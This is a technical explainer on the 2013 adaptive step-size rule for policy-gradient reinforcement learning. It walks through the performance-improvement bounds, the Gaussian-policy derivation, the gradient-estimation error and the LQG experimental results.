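# Adaptive Step Sizes for Policy Gradients with Guaranteed Improvement (Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, 2013)

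## Policy gradients and the step-size problem before 2013

Policy gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that improve an agent's behaviour through small repeated changes to the numbers that govern it. Each change follows the slope of expected reward, and someone has to choose how far to move along it. In *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (2013), Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, all at the Politecnico di Milano, proposed computing this distance instead of guessing it. They derived a lower bound on the gain in expected reward for each distance, and their rule picks the distance that maximises the bound. No update lowers expected reward if the agent knows the slope exactly and the assumptions of the derivation hold. When the agent has to estimate the slope from experience, this guarantee holds only with high probability.

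### The setting

These methods model the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward between 0 and a known maximum R. The next state follows a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and action. Pirotta and colleagues work with continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and motor torques.

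The agent's policy, π, is a probability distribution over actions for each state. A vector of parameters θ fixes that distribution, so the search for a better policy becomes a search for better numbers. The performance of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one, and no policy can have a discounted return above R/(1−γ), which here is 20R. Powers of 1/(1−γ) appear throughout and are a large part of why the guarantees below are so conservative.

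The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. The advantage, A(s,a), is Q(s,a) minus the policy's average return from s, so it is positive when the action is better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Averaging A(s,a) over the actions that a second policy π' would choose gives the advantage of π' over π in that state.

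The policy gradient ∇J(θ) is the vector of slopes of J, one per parameter. A standard theorem expresses it as

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · ∫ d(s) ∫ ∇π(a|s,θ) Q(s,a) da ds

where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s. Following the gradient therefore means making actions with a high Q-value more likely, with most weight on the states that the agent visits most. The formula contains no derivative of the environment's dynamics, which is why an agent can estimate the gradient from recorded trajectories without a model of the world. The update is θ' = θ + α∇J(θ), and α is the step size.

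### What "safe" means

Researchers in this line of work call an update rule safe if it guarantees monotonic improvement. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022), in *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*, require each new policy that the agent runs during learning to have an expected return at least as high as the one before. If the first policy is acceptable, so are all its successors. This definition assumes that the reward already accounts for every kind of damage, whether lost money or an injured bystander, so that a dangerous policy has a low expected return.

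Other papers define safety differently. Some use a safety signal separate from the reward, and some consider only the final policy, which is deployed after training in simulation. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a performance floor and a tolerated error probability δ, and their algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. This definition allows performance to fall as long as it stays above the floor. Monotonic improvement rules out any fall, but the policy may still perform badly if the first one did.

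Since J is an average, the guarantee does not cover single episodes. Suppose the old policy earns 50 in every episode, while the new one earns 60 in 95 episodes out of 100 and nothing in the other five. The average rises from 50 to 57, so the update counts as safe despite the five failures. The guarantee also does not protect against a wrongly specified reward. If a delivery robot's reward includes parcels delivered but not collisions, a policy that delivers more and collides more still counts as an improvement.

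### Choosing a step size

The gradient gives the direction of steepest improvement at the current parameters, but not how far the slope continues. For example, the one-parameter objective J(θ) = −½cθ² has curvature c and its peak at zero. Its gradient is −cθ, so an update with step size α turns θ into (1 − αc)θ. A step size of 1/c reaches the peak in one update. With a hundredth of that, each update removes 1% of the remaining distance, and the agent needs about 230 updates to cover nine tenths of the way. Between 1/c and 2/c, the parameter overshoots the peak on every update but still converges to it. Beyond 2/c, each update moves the parameter farther from the peak, and it diverges. In a real learning problem, the curvature is unknown beforehand and varies from place to place, and every update requires new trajectories.

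In 2013 most practitioners tuned the step size α by hand and then kept it fixed. Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, called the step size, or learning rate, a major drawback of gradient methods, hard to tune in control problems yet essential for good performance. Hand tuning takes whole training runs, some of which fail, and the chosen value may stop working after a small change in the set-up. On the control task in Pirotta and colleagues' tests, a constant step of 0.0001 found the optimum in 499 updates when the policy's standard deviation was 1, but diverged when it was 1.25.

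A decreasing schedule such as α₀/t, where t counts the updates, has better theoretical support. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro laid the groundwork in 1951. Under mild conditions, noisy gradient ascent converges if the sum of the step sizes is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. For policy gradients, this means convergence to a local optimum. However, the guarantee only covers the long run. The user must still choose α₀, and performance can fall by any amount along the way. With α₀ = 0.00001 on the same control task, learning had not converged after 30,000 updates at standard deviations from 0.5 to 2, and it diverged at 5 and 7.5.

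In ordinary numerical optimisation, line search is a good way to choose the step size. It tries several step sizes along the gradient, evaluates the function at each resulting point and keeps a good one. But evaluating J at a single point means running the corresponding policy for many episodes, so Pirotta and colleagues dismiss line search as unfeasible for policy gradients. On a physical machine, the agent would also have to run bad policies to find out that they are bad.

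Expectation-maximisation methods don't need a step size. Kober and Peters start from a lower bound on the logarithm of expected return. The bound measures how probable a new policy would make the trajectories already recorded, with each trajectory weighted by its return, and it equals the true value at the current parameters. Any parameters that raise the bound therefore raise the return. For policies in the exponential family, which includes Gaussian ones, the maximum has a closed form, so the agent can move to it directly. Their algorithm, PoWER, learned to play ball-in-a-cup on a real robot arm after a human had demonstrated the movement. The returns must not be negative, because they serve as weights, and the guarantee holds for an exact expectation, which in practice is estimated from a limited number of trajectories. The method also replaces gradient ascent, so it doesn't provide a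 step size for following the gradient. The 2013 rule uses the same central idea to choose the step size α, by maximising a lower bound on performance.

### Conservative and safe policy iteration

The Milan group used a bound from a different family of algorithms, policy iteration. Policy iteration alternates between computing the Q-function of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. With exact values, each switch improves performance or leaves it unchanged. But if the estimated values are off by up to ε, the greedy policy can be worse than its predecessor by up to 2γε/(1−γ), which is 38 times the error at γ = 0.95. In practice, the performance of approximate policy iteration tends to rise quickly at first and then stall or oscillate.

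Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to move only part of the way. Their conservative policy iteration mixes the old policy π with a greedy or nearly greedy policy π':

π_new = (1−α)π + απ'

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1: in each state the agent follows π' with probability α and π otherwise. Let Ā be the advantage of π' over π, averaged over the states that π visits. For small α performance changes by αĀ/(1−γ) plus terms of order α², so a small enough mixture helps whenever Ā is positive, even if π' chooses badly in some states. To find out how small is small enough, Kakade and Langford bounded the second-order terms. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and R, their bound in its simplest form is

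gain ≥ α/(1−γ) · (Ā − 2αR/(1−γ))

The right-hand side is a parabola in α. Its peak lies at α = (1−γ)Ā/(4R), where the gain is at least Ā²/(8R). If γ = 0.95 and the greedy policy has an average advantage of a tenth of R, which is large, the agent follows the greedy policy one time in 800 and is guaranteed a gain of 0.00125R. Thomas and colleagues later tried the algorithm on a small gridworld and found that it needed more trajectories than their plots could show before it first changed the policy. They also point out, fairly, that the original analysis was meant to explain how the method scales to larger problems, not to provide a practical way to ensure safety.

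The 2002 paper also describes a problem with policy gradients that no step-size rule can fix. In a chain of 50 states where random actions mostly lead away from the goal, an agent that acts at random needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps to reach it. Until then, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero, so the update is zero for any step size α.

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, kept the mixture and sharpened the bound. Their algorithm picks the new policy that maximises a lower bound on the improvement and stops once it can guarantee none. The paper appeared in the same year as the step-size rule and shares two of its authors. Kakade and Langford had assumed the worst about how much the two policies differ. Safe Policy Iteration puts the actual difference into the formula, and in its simplest version the mixing weight becomes

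α = (1−γ)Ā / (γ ‖π'−π‖∞² ‖Q‖∞)

with a cap at 1. The norm ‖π'−π‖∞ is the largest difference between the two policies in any state and runs from 0 to 2. Because the formula contains its square, a target at distance 0.2 allows a weight up to a hundred times larger than a target at distance 2 with the same average advantage. A second variant gives each state its own mixing weight and leaves the policy alone wherever the target offers no advantage.

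In the 2021 extended version, *Safe Policy Iteration*, Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues replaced the largest difference in any state with the average difference over the states that the agent visits. They show that the resulting guarantee is never worse than that of conservative policy iteration. They also prove that the algorithm reaches the optimal policy in finitely many steps, provided that the optimum is unique and every policy visits every state. However, their general bound on the remaining gap to the optimum shrinks like 1/N after N updates, whereas the gap under plain policy iteration with exact values shrinks exponentially, so small steps make sense only when the agent's value estimates are unreliable.

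The guarantees are also weakest there. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) object in *Reliable Critics* that the improvement bounds of both methods assume accurate value estimates for every state and action, which an agent with approximate value functions does not have. The objection is a little too strong for conservative policy iteration, whose formula for α needs only R and the single average Ā. But an agent that overestimates Ā takes too large a step, and the exact bound does not protect against that error.

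### The bound between two policies

The step-size rule takes over from Safe Policy Iteration an inequality that holds for any two policies, however the second came about. In the continuous form that Pirotta and colleagues use, it reads

J(θ') − J(θ) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · ∫ d(s) A_π'(s) ds − γ/(2(1−γ)²) · ‖π'−π‖∞² · ‖Q‖∞

The left side is the new policy's performance minus the old policy's. The integral on the right is the average advantage Ā from before, where A_π'(s) is the advantage of the new policy over the old one in state s, and d(s) weights each state by how often the old policy visits it. An agent can estimate this integral from data it already has, because it involves only the old policy's states and Q-values.

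The second term is a penalty for using the wrong states. Kakade and Langford also gave an exact identity, in which the gain equals the average advantage over the states that the new policy visits, divided by 1−γ. Nobody knows those states before running the new policy, so the bound uses the old policy's states instead and subtracts the largest error this could cause. The distributions of visited states can differ by at most γ/(1−γ) times the distance between the policies, and the new policy's advantage in any state is at most half that distance times ‖Q‖∞, the largest Q-value anywhere. Multiplying these two limits and dividing by 1−γ, as in the identity, gives the penalty, which is why it contains the square of the distance.

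The factor γ/(2(1−γ)²) is large: 190 at γ = 0.95 and 4,950 at γ = 0.99. The largest Q-value can be as high as R/(1−γ). If it is, then at γ = 0.95 a new policy that shifts just half a percent of its probability from some actions to others, a distance of 0.01, incurs a penalty of 0.38R. Its average advantage must then exceed 0.019R for the bound to guarantee any gain.

The inequality is still useful because the penalty depends on the square of the policy change. Halving a small change roughly halves the first term and quarters the penalty, so if the average advantage is positive in the initial direction of change, a short enough step guarantees an improvement. For a mixture of two policies, the distance is proportional to α. A gradient step changes parameters instead of probabilities, so how far the policy moves for a given α depends on the form of the policy. Pirotta and colleagues therefore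 turned to the Gaussian case.

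## How the 2013 rule works when the gradient is known

To derive a step size from the inequality for two arbitrary policies, Pirotta and colleagues had to write its two terms, the average advantage and the penalty, as functions of α. They assume here that the agent knows the exact gradient and, where necessary, the Q-function.

### A bound for any smooth policy

In each state, the advantage of the new policy over the old one equals the difference between their action densities, weighted by the Q-function:

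A_π'(s) = ∫ (π(a|s,θ') − π(a|s,θ)) Q(s,a) da

This holds because the old policy's average return from s is the average of Q(s,a) over that policy's actions. A lower bound on the average advantage therefore requires a lower bound on how much each action's density changes.

Taylor's theorem splits the change in π(a|s,θ) from θ to θ' into a linear part, α∇π(a|s,θ)ᵀ∇J(θ), and a remainder of order α² that depends on the second derivatives of π somewhere between θ and θ'. By the policy gradient theorem, the linear part contributes exactly α‖∇J(θ)‖₂² to the gain in performance, where ‖∇J(θ)‖₂² is the sum of the squared partial derivatives of J. This would be the whole gain if the gradient of J were constant along the step.

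The distance between the two policies also has a part proportional to α and a part proportional to α², and the penalty contains the square of that distance. Together these pieces form Theorem 3.3 of the 2013 paper, which in shortened notation reads

gain ≥ ‖∇J‖₂² α + Cα² − K(Uα + Vα²)²

K is γ‖Q‖∞/(2(1−γ)²), the factor from the general inequality. U and V measure how strongly the density changes, to first and second order, in the state where it changes most. C is the worst contribution the Taylor remainder can make to the average advantage.

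The right-hand side expands to a polynomial of degree four in α. It is zero at α = 0 and, unless the gradient is zero, rises from there with slope ‖∇J‖₂². For large α, the term −KV²α⁴ dominates and makes the bound negative. The derivative is a cubic whose coefficients of α³ and α² are negative and whose constant term is positive, so its coefficients change sign once, whatever the sign of the coefficient of α. By Descartes' rule of signs, it has exactly one positive root. The bound therefore has a single peak for α > 0, and a textbook formula for cubic roots gives its location.

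C, U and V are hard to compute because they involve integrals over all actions and, for U and V, the worst case over all states. C and V also depend on second derivatives between θ and θ'. The distance between these points grows with α, so C and V are constants only if a bound on those derivatives holds everywhere. Papini and colleagues later credited Theorem 3.3 as the first improvement guarantee for policy gradients, but noted that nobody can compute its terms in practice. One of the conference's reviewers called it extraneous to the main result. Pirotta and colleagues replied that it was a starting point for other kinds of policy. They had already cut one such derivation from their drafts, for Gibbs policies, which choose actions with probabilities proportional to exponentials. The reviewer was right as far as the algorithm is concerned, because the Gaussian rule is derived from the general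 inequality without using the theorem.

### The Gaussian case

A Gaussian policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean θᵀφ(s) and fixed standard deviation σ. The features φ(s) are numbers that describe the state, such as a position and a speed. Changing θ shifts the distribution without changing its shape, which makes both parts of the bound easy to control.

Lemma 4.1 deals with the second derivatives. If x = (a − θᵀφ(s))/σ is the action's distance from the mean in standard deviations, then

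∂²π/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = φᵢ(s)φⱼ(s)/(√(2π)σ³) · (x² − 1)e^(−x²/2)

The factor (x² − 1)e^(−x²/2) has its largest absolute value, 1, at the mean. The second derivative therefore never exceeds |φᵢ(s)φⱼ(s)|/(√(2π)σ³), whatever the action and the parameters. It follows that the density of every action changes by at least

α∇π(a|s,θ)ᵀ∇J(θ) − α²/(√(2π)σ³) · (|∇J|ᵀ|φ(s)|)²

Here |∇J| and |φ(s)| are the vectors of absolute values. The α² term in the proof is twice as large as Taylor's theorem requires.

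Lemma 4.2 bounds the distance between the policies with Pinsker's inequality. The inequality limits the distance between two distributions to √(2D), where D is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two normal distributions with the same σ, D is the squared difference of the means divided by 2σ², so the distance is at most the difference of the means divided by σ. A gradient step moves the mean in state s by α∇Jᵀφ(s). If no feature exceeds Mφ in absolute value, this is at most αMφ‖∇J‖₁, where ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Hence

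‖π'−π‖∞ ≤ αMφ‖∇J‖₁/σ

For small steps, the true distance is about 80% of the upper bound from Pinsker's inequality, so squaring the bound overstates the penalty by up to 57% (a factor of π/2).

The distance bound is proportional to α, with no α² part, so its square adds nothing beyond α² to the penalty. The result is Theorem 4.3, a bound that is quadratic in the step size:

gain ≥ α‖∇J‖₂² − α²(C₁ + C₂)

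C₁ = 1/((1−γ)√(2π)σ³) · ∫ d(s) (|∇J|ᵀ|φ(s)|)² ∫ Q(s,a) da ds

C₂ = γMφ²‖∇J‖₁²‖Q‖∞ / (2(1−γ)²σ²)

C₁ covers the curvature of the density, and C₂ covers the shift in the states that the agent visits. The right-hand side is a parabola, and Corollary 4.4 gives its peak:

α* = ‖∇J‖₂² / (2(C₁ + C₂))

At this step size the guaranteed gain is ½α*‖∇J‖₂², half the gain estimated from the slope alone. Any step between 0 and 2α* guarantees some gain. A step 50% longer than α* guarantees three quarters as much as α* does.

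### A step size without the Q-function

To use α*, the agent must know the largest Q-value anywhere and the integral of Q over all actions. Corollary 5.1 replaces every Q-value with its ceiling R/(1−γ), every feature with Mφ, and the integral over actions with the size |A| of the action set, which for a single action is the length of an interval. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (2017), later collected the constants into a single number c:

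gain ≥ α‖∇J‖₂² − α²c‖∇J‖₁²

c = RMφ²/((1−γ)²σ²) · ( |A|/(√(2π)σ) + γ/(2(1−γ)) )

The step that maximises this bound is

α̃* = ‖∇J‖₂² / (2c‖∇J‖₁²)

and it guarantees a gain of ‖∇J‖₂⁴/(4c‖∇J‖₁²). The designer knows everything in c before learning begins. Since the simplification only makes the penalty larger, α̃* is never longer than α*.

The Milan group tested the rule on the linear-quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, which shows how small these steps are. The state s is a single number, and the next state is s + a plus noise. The reward is −½(s² + a²), so the agent should bring the state towards zero without using large actions. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its mean action is θs. States and actions both lie between −2 and 2, so the action set has length |A| = 4. The only feature is the state itself, so Mφ = 2. The rewards run from −4 to 0, and adding 4 to each makes them non-negative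 and gives R = 4.

With γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the bracketed term in c is 1.60 + 4.50, which makes c about 9,750 and the step size about 5.1×10⁻⁵. The table gives the step size for other settings. These figures are a worked example of the formula, not results from the 2013 paper.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 5.1×10⁻⁵ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 7.0×10⁻⁶ | 3.0×10⁻⁵ |
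| γ = 0.99 | 1.5×10⁻⁸ | 6.1×10⁻⁸ | 2.5×10⁻⁷ |

Suppose the slope of J is −10 at γ = 0.9 and σ = 1. One update then moves θ by −0.0005 and guarantees a gain of 0.0026. Papini and colleagues put the optimum for this discount factor near θ = −0.59, where the expected return is about −13.2. An agent that starts at θ = 0 would need more than 1,100 updates to reach that optimum, even if the slope stayed at −10. At γ = 0.95 and σ = 1, the formula's step size is about a fourteenth of 0.0001, the best hand-picked constant.

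The discount factor has the largest effect on the step size, which shrinks roughly with the cube of 1−γ when γ is close to 1. Two of the three factors of 1−γ come from the general inequality, and the third comes from the bound R/(1−γ) on the Q-values. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the step size about 840 times smaller. The gradient usually grows as γ rises, which partly offsets the effect of the smaller step size on the change in θ.

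The step grows with σ² when the state-shift part of the bracket dominates, and with σ³ when the |A| part does. In the LQG problem with γ = 0.9, the two parts are equal at σ ≈ 0.35. When σ is small, the policy's bell curve is narrow and hardly overlaps with a slightly shifted copy of itself, so even a small change in θ produces a very different policy. More randomness therefore allows longer safe steps, but Pirotta and colleagues point out that too much produces very bad policies whose performance barely depends on θ.

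### What the derivation assumes

Four of the assumptions concern the policy:

- The action is a single number. Both the σ³ in Lemma 4.1 and the use of a length for |A| rely on this. A robot arm with several motors needs new constants, because the peak height of the density depends on the number of dimensions and |A| becomes a volume.
- The mean is linear in the features. The mean then moves by exactly α∇Jᵀφ(s), and the second derivatives in Lemma 4.1 contain only products of features. If a neural network computes the mean, the network's own curvature enters as well.
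- The standard deviation σ is fixed. Both lemmas use this. If the agent also learned σ, the divergence between the old and new policy would gain extra terms, and the bound on the second derivatives would grow without limit as σ approached zero.
- No feature exceeds Mφ in absolute value. Lemma 4.2 needs this to limit how far the mean can move in any state.

A reviewer called the fixed σ a mild assumption, and Pirotta and colleagues replied that they had worked out the case of a varying σ in early drafts but cut it for space. The assumption is more restrictive for an agent that should explore widely at first and act more precisely later. The designer can lower σ between updates and recompute the step, but each reduction makes the step smaller, and the guarantee does not cover the change in σ.

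The rewards must lie between 0 and R. The lower limit matters because the proof multiplies the lower bound on the density change by Q(s,a), and a negative Q(s,a) would reverse the inequality. The LQG rewards are negative, so the worked example adds 4 to each. At γ = 0.9 this raises every policy's return by 40, so neither the gradient nor the gain from an update changes.

Shifting the rewards more than necessary, however, makes the step smaller. If a task's rewards lie between 100 and 101, then R = 101, and the simplified step is 101 times smaller than after subtracting 100 from every reward, although the task is the same. Papini and colleagues state the bound with the same c for rewards between −R and R. Q-values can then span a range of 2R/(1−γ), twice what the state-shift penalty covers, so it is safer to shift the rewards first.

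The finite action set is the most awkward assumption, because a normal distribution gives every real number a positive density. Papini and colleagues call the |A| term problematic for this reason. In the LQG problem with σ = 1, a policy with θ = −0.6 has a mean action of −1.2 in state 2, and about 21% of its draws fall below the limit of −2. If the agent replaces those draws with −2, that single action has about a fifth of the probability and the policy is no longer Gaussian. If the environment clips the actions, the policy stays Gaussian, but |A| is infinite and the formula gives a step of zero.

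The problem is in the proof more than in the rule. |A| appears because Lemma 4.1 uses the peak value of the second derivative for every action, including those in the tails, where the density hardly changes. Integrating the absolute second derivative over the whole real line instead gives a finite value, about 0.97·|φᵢ(s)φⱼ(s)|/σ². With the factor ½ from Taylor's theorem, the term |A|/(√(2π)σ) in c then becomes 0.48 for an action set of any size. The worked example used a larger value, 1.60, so its step size is also safe for an unbounded Gaussian. The Milan group's later bound also averages over actions and has no |A| in it.

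This correction speeds up learning only a little. Even with the exact distance between the two Gaussians in place of Pinsker's inequality, the step at γ = 0.9 and σ = 1 would not quite double. The step is small mainly because the rule treats every state and every Q-value as the worst possible.

### What adapts and what stays fixed

The simplified formula depends on the gradient only through the ratio ‖∇J‖₂²/‖∇J‖₁². With m parameters, this ratio lies between 1/m, when all slopes are equally steep, and 1, when only one slope differs from zero. For slopes of 3 and 4, it is 25/49, or about 0.51. Multiplying the whole gradient by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. With a single parameter the ratio is always 1, so the simplified step size in the LQG problem is constant, at 5.1×10⁻⁵ when γ = 0.9 and σ = 1. The changes in θ still shrink near the optimum, but only because the gradient shrinks.

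A constant step is enough for convergence here, so the agent doesn't need a decreasing schedule. The rule's step is never below 1/(2cm), so each update improves performance by at least ‖∇J‖₂²/(4cm). Because performance cannot exceed R/(1−γ), these gains must approach zero, and so must the gradient. The point the agent approaches may be only a local optimum.

The formula also adjusts to the units of the reward, so a designer who changes them doesn't have to retune the step size by hand. Counting rewards in cents instead of euros makes R and the gradient a hundred times larger and α̃* a hundred times smaller, so the change in θ stays the same.

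The rule is even more cautious when there are many parameters. If m slopes all equal g, the guaranteed gain is g²/(4c) whether m is 1 or 100. This is because the proof allows for a state in which every feature is at its limit and they all shift the mean in the same direction. Some feature sets make such a state impossible. For example, if the features divide the state space into 100 cells and only the current cell's feature is non-zero, a step 10,000 times longer would still be safe when all slopes are equal.

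The full step α* adapts more, because it also depends on the Q-function and on the states that the agent visits. Even with one parameter, where the gradient cancels out, α* changes as the policy does. In the LQG problem, a better policy tends to have higher Q-values, which shorten the step, but it also keeps the state closer to zero, where the feature is small, which lengthens it. Following these changes requires the exact Q-function for every new policy, which an agent can have in the LQG problem but not when it must learn from recorded trajectories alone.

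## Estimated gradients and the 2013 experiments

An agent that learns from trajectories has only an estimate of each slope, which can be too steep, too flat or of the wrong sign. Pirotta and colleagues therefore bound the error in each component of the estimated gradient. The estimated slope ĝᵢ for parameter i differs from the true slope by εᵢ or more with probability at most δ. They insert these bounds into the simplified inequality with the constant c, where the gradient is the only unknown.

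### Margins for error

The gradient appears in both the gain and the penalty, and caution works in opposite directions in the two places. The gain is smaller than it looks if the true slope is flatter than the estimate, and the penalty is larger than it looks if the true slope is steeper. Theorem 5.2 uses the flattest plausible slopes for the gain and the steepest for the penalty:

lowᵢ = max(|ĝᵢ| − εᵢ, 0)

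highᵢ = |ĝᵢ| + εᵢ

gain ≥ α‖low‖₂² − α²c‖high‖₁²

The step size that maximises this bound is

α̂* = ‖low‖₂² / (2c‖high‖₁²)

With m parameters, the theorem's bound holds with probability at least (1−δ)^m. When no component of the estimated gradient exceeds its error, every lowᵢ is zero, so the step size is zero and learning stops. The agent then needs more trajectories per estimate to continue.

The margins for estimation error reduce the step size and guaranteed gain slightly when the gradient is steep and much more near the optimum. In the LQG problem with γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and an error of 0.5, an estimated slope of −10 gives a step 82% as long as with an exact gradient, and the guaranteed gain falls from 0.0026 to 0.0019. At an estimated slope of −1, the step is a ninth as long as with an exact gradient and the guaranteed gain is a thirty-sixth as large. At −0.5, the step is zero, so the policy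 stops changing.

### How many trajectories an estimate needs

Pirotta and colleagues work out the error for two gradient estimators. REINFORCE multiplies the discounted return of a whole trajectory by the sum of ∇log π(a|s,θ) over all its actions, then averages over N trajectories. This pairs each action with every reward, including earlier ones that it could not have influenced. The pairs with earlier rewards average to zero but add noise. PGT, which is equivalent to G(PO)MDP, pairs each action only with the rewards from that action onwards.

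The error bound comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which says that an unbiased estimate misses its target by ε or more with probability at most its variance divided by ε². For trajectories of H steps, the required batch sizes are

N (REINFORCE) = R²Mφ² / (δε²σ²(1−γ)²) · H(1−γ^H)²

N (PGT) = R²Mφ² / (δε²σ²(1−γ)²) · [ (1−γ^(2H))/(1−γ²) + Hγ^(2H) − 2γ^H(1−γ^H)/(1−γ) ]

For example, with the LQG values R = 4, Mφ = 2, σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, 20-step trajectories, an error of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, REINFORCE needs about 3.95 million trajectories for a single update and PGT needs about 0.86 million. With 100 steps per trajectory, the figures rise to 25.6 million and 1.35 million, because the REINFORCE bound keeps growing with the horizon while the PGT bound levels off. Halving either the error or σ quadruples both numbers, and halving σ also shortens the safe step.

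The formulas leave out the error from cutting trajectories off after H steps. The theorem concerns the gradient of an infinite discounted sum, but the estimators use only the first H rewards. At γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 20 carry 12% of the total discount weight. Longer trajectories reduce this error, but collecting more trajectories of the same length does not.

### What the theorem covers

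The probability applies to each update separately. For all the error bounds to hold throughout 10,000 updates with probability 95%, without further assumptions, δ must be 0.05/10,000. The PGT batch in the example then grows from 0.86 million to 17 billion trajectories per update. This is a worst case, since an estimate outside its error bound does not necessarily make the policy worse. In later LQG tests with adaptive batch sizes, Papini and colleagues saw no harmful updates even at large values of δ, which they attributed to loose bounds.

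The expression (1−δ)^m also assumes that the errors of the m components are independent. They generally are not, because the agent estimates all components from the same trajectories. Without independence, the probability that every bound holds is only guaranteed to be at least 1−mδ. For 20 parameters and δ = 0.05, the first expression gives 36% and the second gives zero. Reducing δ to 0.0025 raises the second to 95%, but requires 20 times as many trajectories.

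A more serious gap is that Theorem 5.2 describes an update along the true gradient, with a step size computed from the estimate, while an agent that doesn't know the true gradient has to move along the estimated one. With several parameters, the formula can then fail even if every error stays within its bound. The main paper omits the theorem's proof, which might close this gap.

For example, suppose the error is 0.6 for every component, and the agent estimates one slope of 1 and a hundred slopes of 0.3. Only the first exceeds its error, so ‖low‖₂² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and for a very short step the formula guarantees a gain of 0.16α. But the true slopes could be 0.4 for the first parameter and −0.3 for each of the others. A step along the estimate then changes performance by (1 × 0.4 − 100 × 0.3 × 0.3)α = −8.6α. The formula counts the other hundred parameters as contributing nothing, but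 the step moves them in the wrong direction and lowers performance. This counterexample is not from the 2013 paper.

The bound holds again if the agent leaves unchanged every parameter whose estimated slope is smaller than its error, because all the remaining slopes then have the right sign. In the example, the gain for a very short step is then at least 0.4α. The Milan group's later methods avoid the problem in other ways. In 2017, Papini and colleagues moved only the parameter with the largest estimated slope, and they later bounded the gain along the estimated gradient directly, using its inner product with the true gradient. The gap does not affect the 2013 experiments, which had only one parameter. The original formula is sound in that case because an estimate that exceeds its error has the right sign.

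### The test with exact gradients

The first experiment used the LQG problem with γ = 0.95 and the full step size α*. Every run started at θ = 0 and ended when θ was within 0.01 of the optimum, −0.6037, or after 30,000 updates. Pirotta and colleagues compared the rule with constant steps from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, each ten times the last. The table shows the best of these constants for each standard deviation.

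| σ | Best constant step | Updates with that constant | Updates with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 1,675 | 24,106 |
| 0.75 | 10⁻⁴ | 697 | 7,271 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 499 | 3,279 |
| 1.25 | 10⁻⁵ | 3,348 | 1,838 |
| 1.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 2,342 | 1,172 |
| 1.75 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,714 | 813 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,287 | 598 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁶ | 2,163 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 849 | 58 |

The rule converged at all nine settings, whereas the most reliable constant step, 10⁻⁵, converged at seven. At small standard deviations, however, the rule was up to 14 times slower than the best constant. It was faster at larger ones, partly because the constants tested were widely spaced. The number of updates is roughly inversely proportional to the step, so at σ = 2 a constant of 2.5×10⁻⁵ should need about 500 updates, fewer than the rule's 598. Finding that constant would take several trials, but anyone who knows the LQG problem well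 enough to compute α* can also compute the best policy directly.

Two reviewers doubted that a single update was enough at σ = 5, and one called the result hard to believe or a very lucky coincidence. Pirotta and colleagues replied that it was not a mistake. They wrote that any fixed step between 3.28×10⁻⁶ and 3.39×10⁻⁶ would also bring θ within 0.01 of the optimum in one update, but that small changes to the step might cause divergence.

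Their interval can be checked by hand. If states and actions have no limits and the policy is the only source of noise, the expected return is

J(θ) = −½ [ (4/3)P + σ²(1+γP)/(1−γ) ], where P = (1+θ²)/(1−γ(1+θ)²)

The formula holds as long as γ(1+θ)² is below 1. It gives the published optimum of −0.6037 and, at γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the best return of −13.21 that Papini and colleagues report. At σ = 5, the slope at θ = 0 is about −181,000, and dividing the distance to the optimum by this slope gives exactly the paper's interval. The rule's first step happened to fall within a window 3% wide, so the reviewer could fairly call it a "coincidence".

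The same calculation also casts doubt on whether the experiment meets the theorem's assumptions. With states and actions limited to between −2 and 2, as in the paper, a general bound from later work by Papini and colleagues keeps the slope at σ = 5 below about 510. A slope of 181,000 is possible only if the exact gradient came from the problem without those limits, where rewards have no lower bound and the theorem does not apply. The rule's good behaviour in this experiment is therefore evidence that it works somewhat beyond its assumptions, but it does not demonstrate the guarantee.

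The comparison also puts constant steps at a disadvantage, because Pirotta and colleagues counted a run as divergent as soon as θ left the interval from −1 to 0. At σ = 1.25, a constant step of 10⁻⁴ takes θ from 0 to −1.18 in the first update, which ends the run. But by the formula above, that update raises the expected return from −326 to −54, close to the maximum of −41, and the slope at the new point leads back towards the optimum. At σ = 1.75, it is correct to count the run as divergent, because the first update produces a policy under which the state grows so fast that the expected return is minus infinity.

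### The test with estimated gradients

For the second experiment, Pirotta and colleagues set γ = 0.9 and σ = 1 and estimated the gradient from 20-step trajectories. Each run started at θ = 0 and stopped when the step size α̂* reached zero. The first four columns of the table show their results. The total assumes that every update draws fresh trajectories. The expected return comes from the formula above, which gives −56.7 at the start and −13.2 at the optimum, θ ≈ −0.59.

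| Estimator | Trajectories per update | Updates before stopping | Final θ | Total trajectories | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10,000 | 822 | −0.0030 | 8.2 million | −54.0 |
| REINFORCE | 100,000 | 51,731 | −0.3068 | 5.2 billion | −15.0 |
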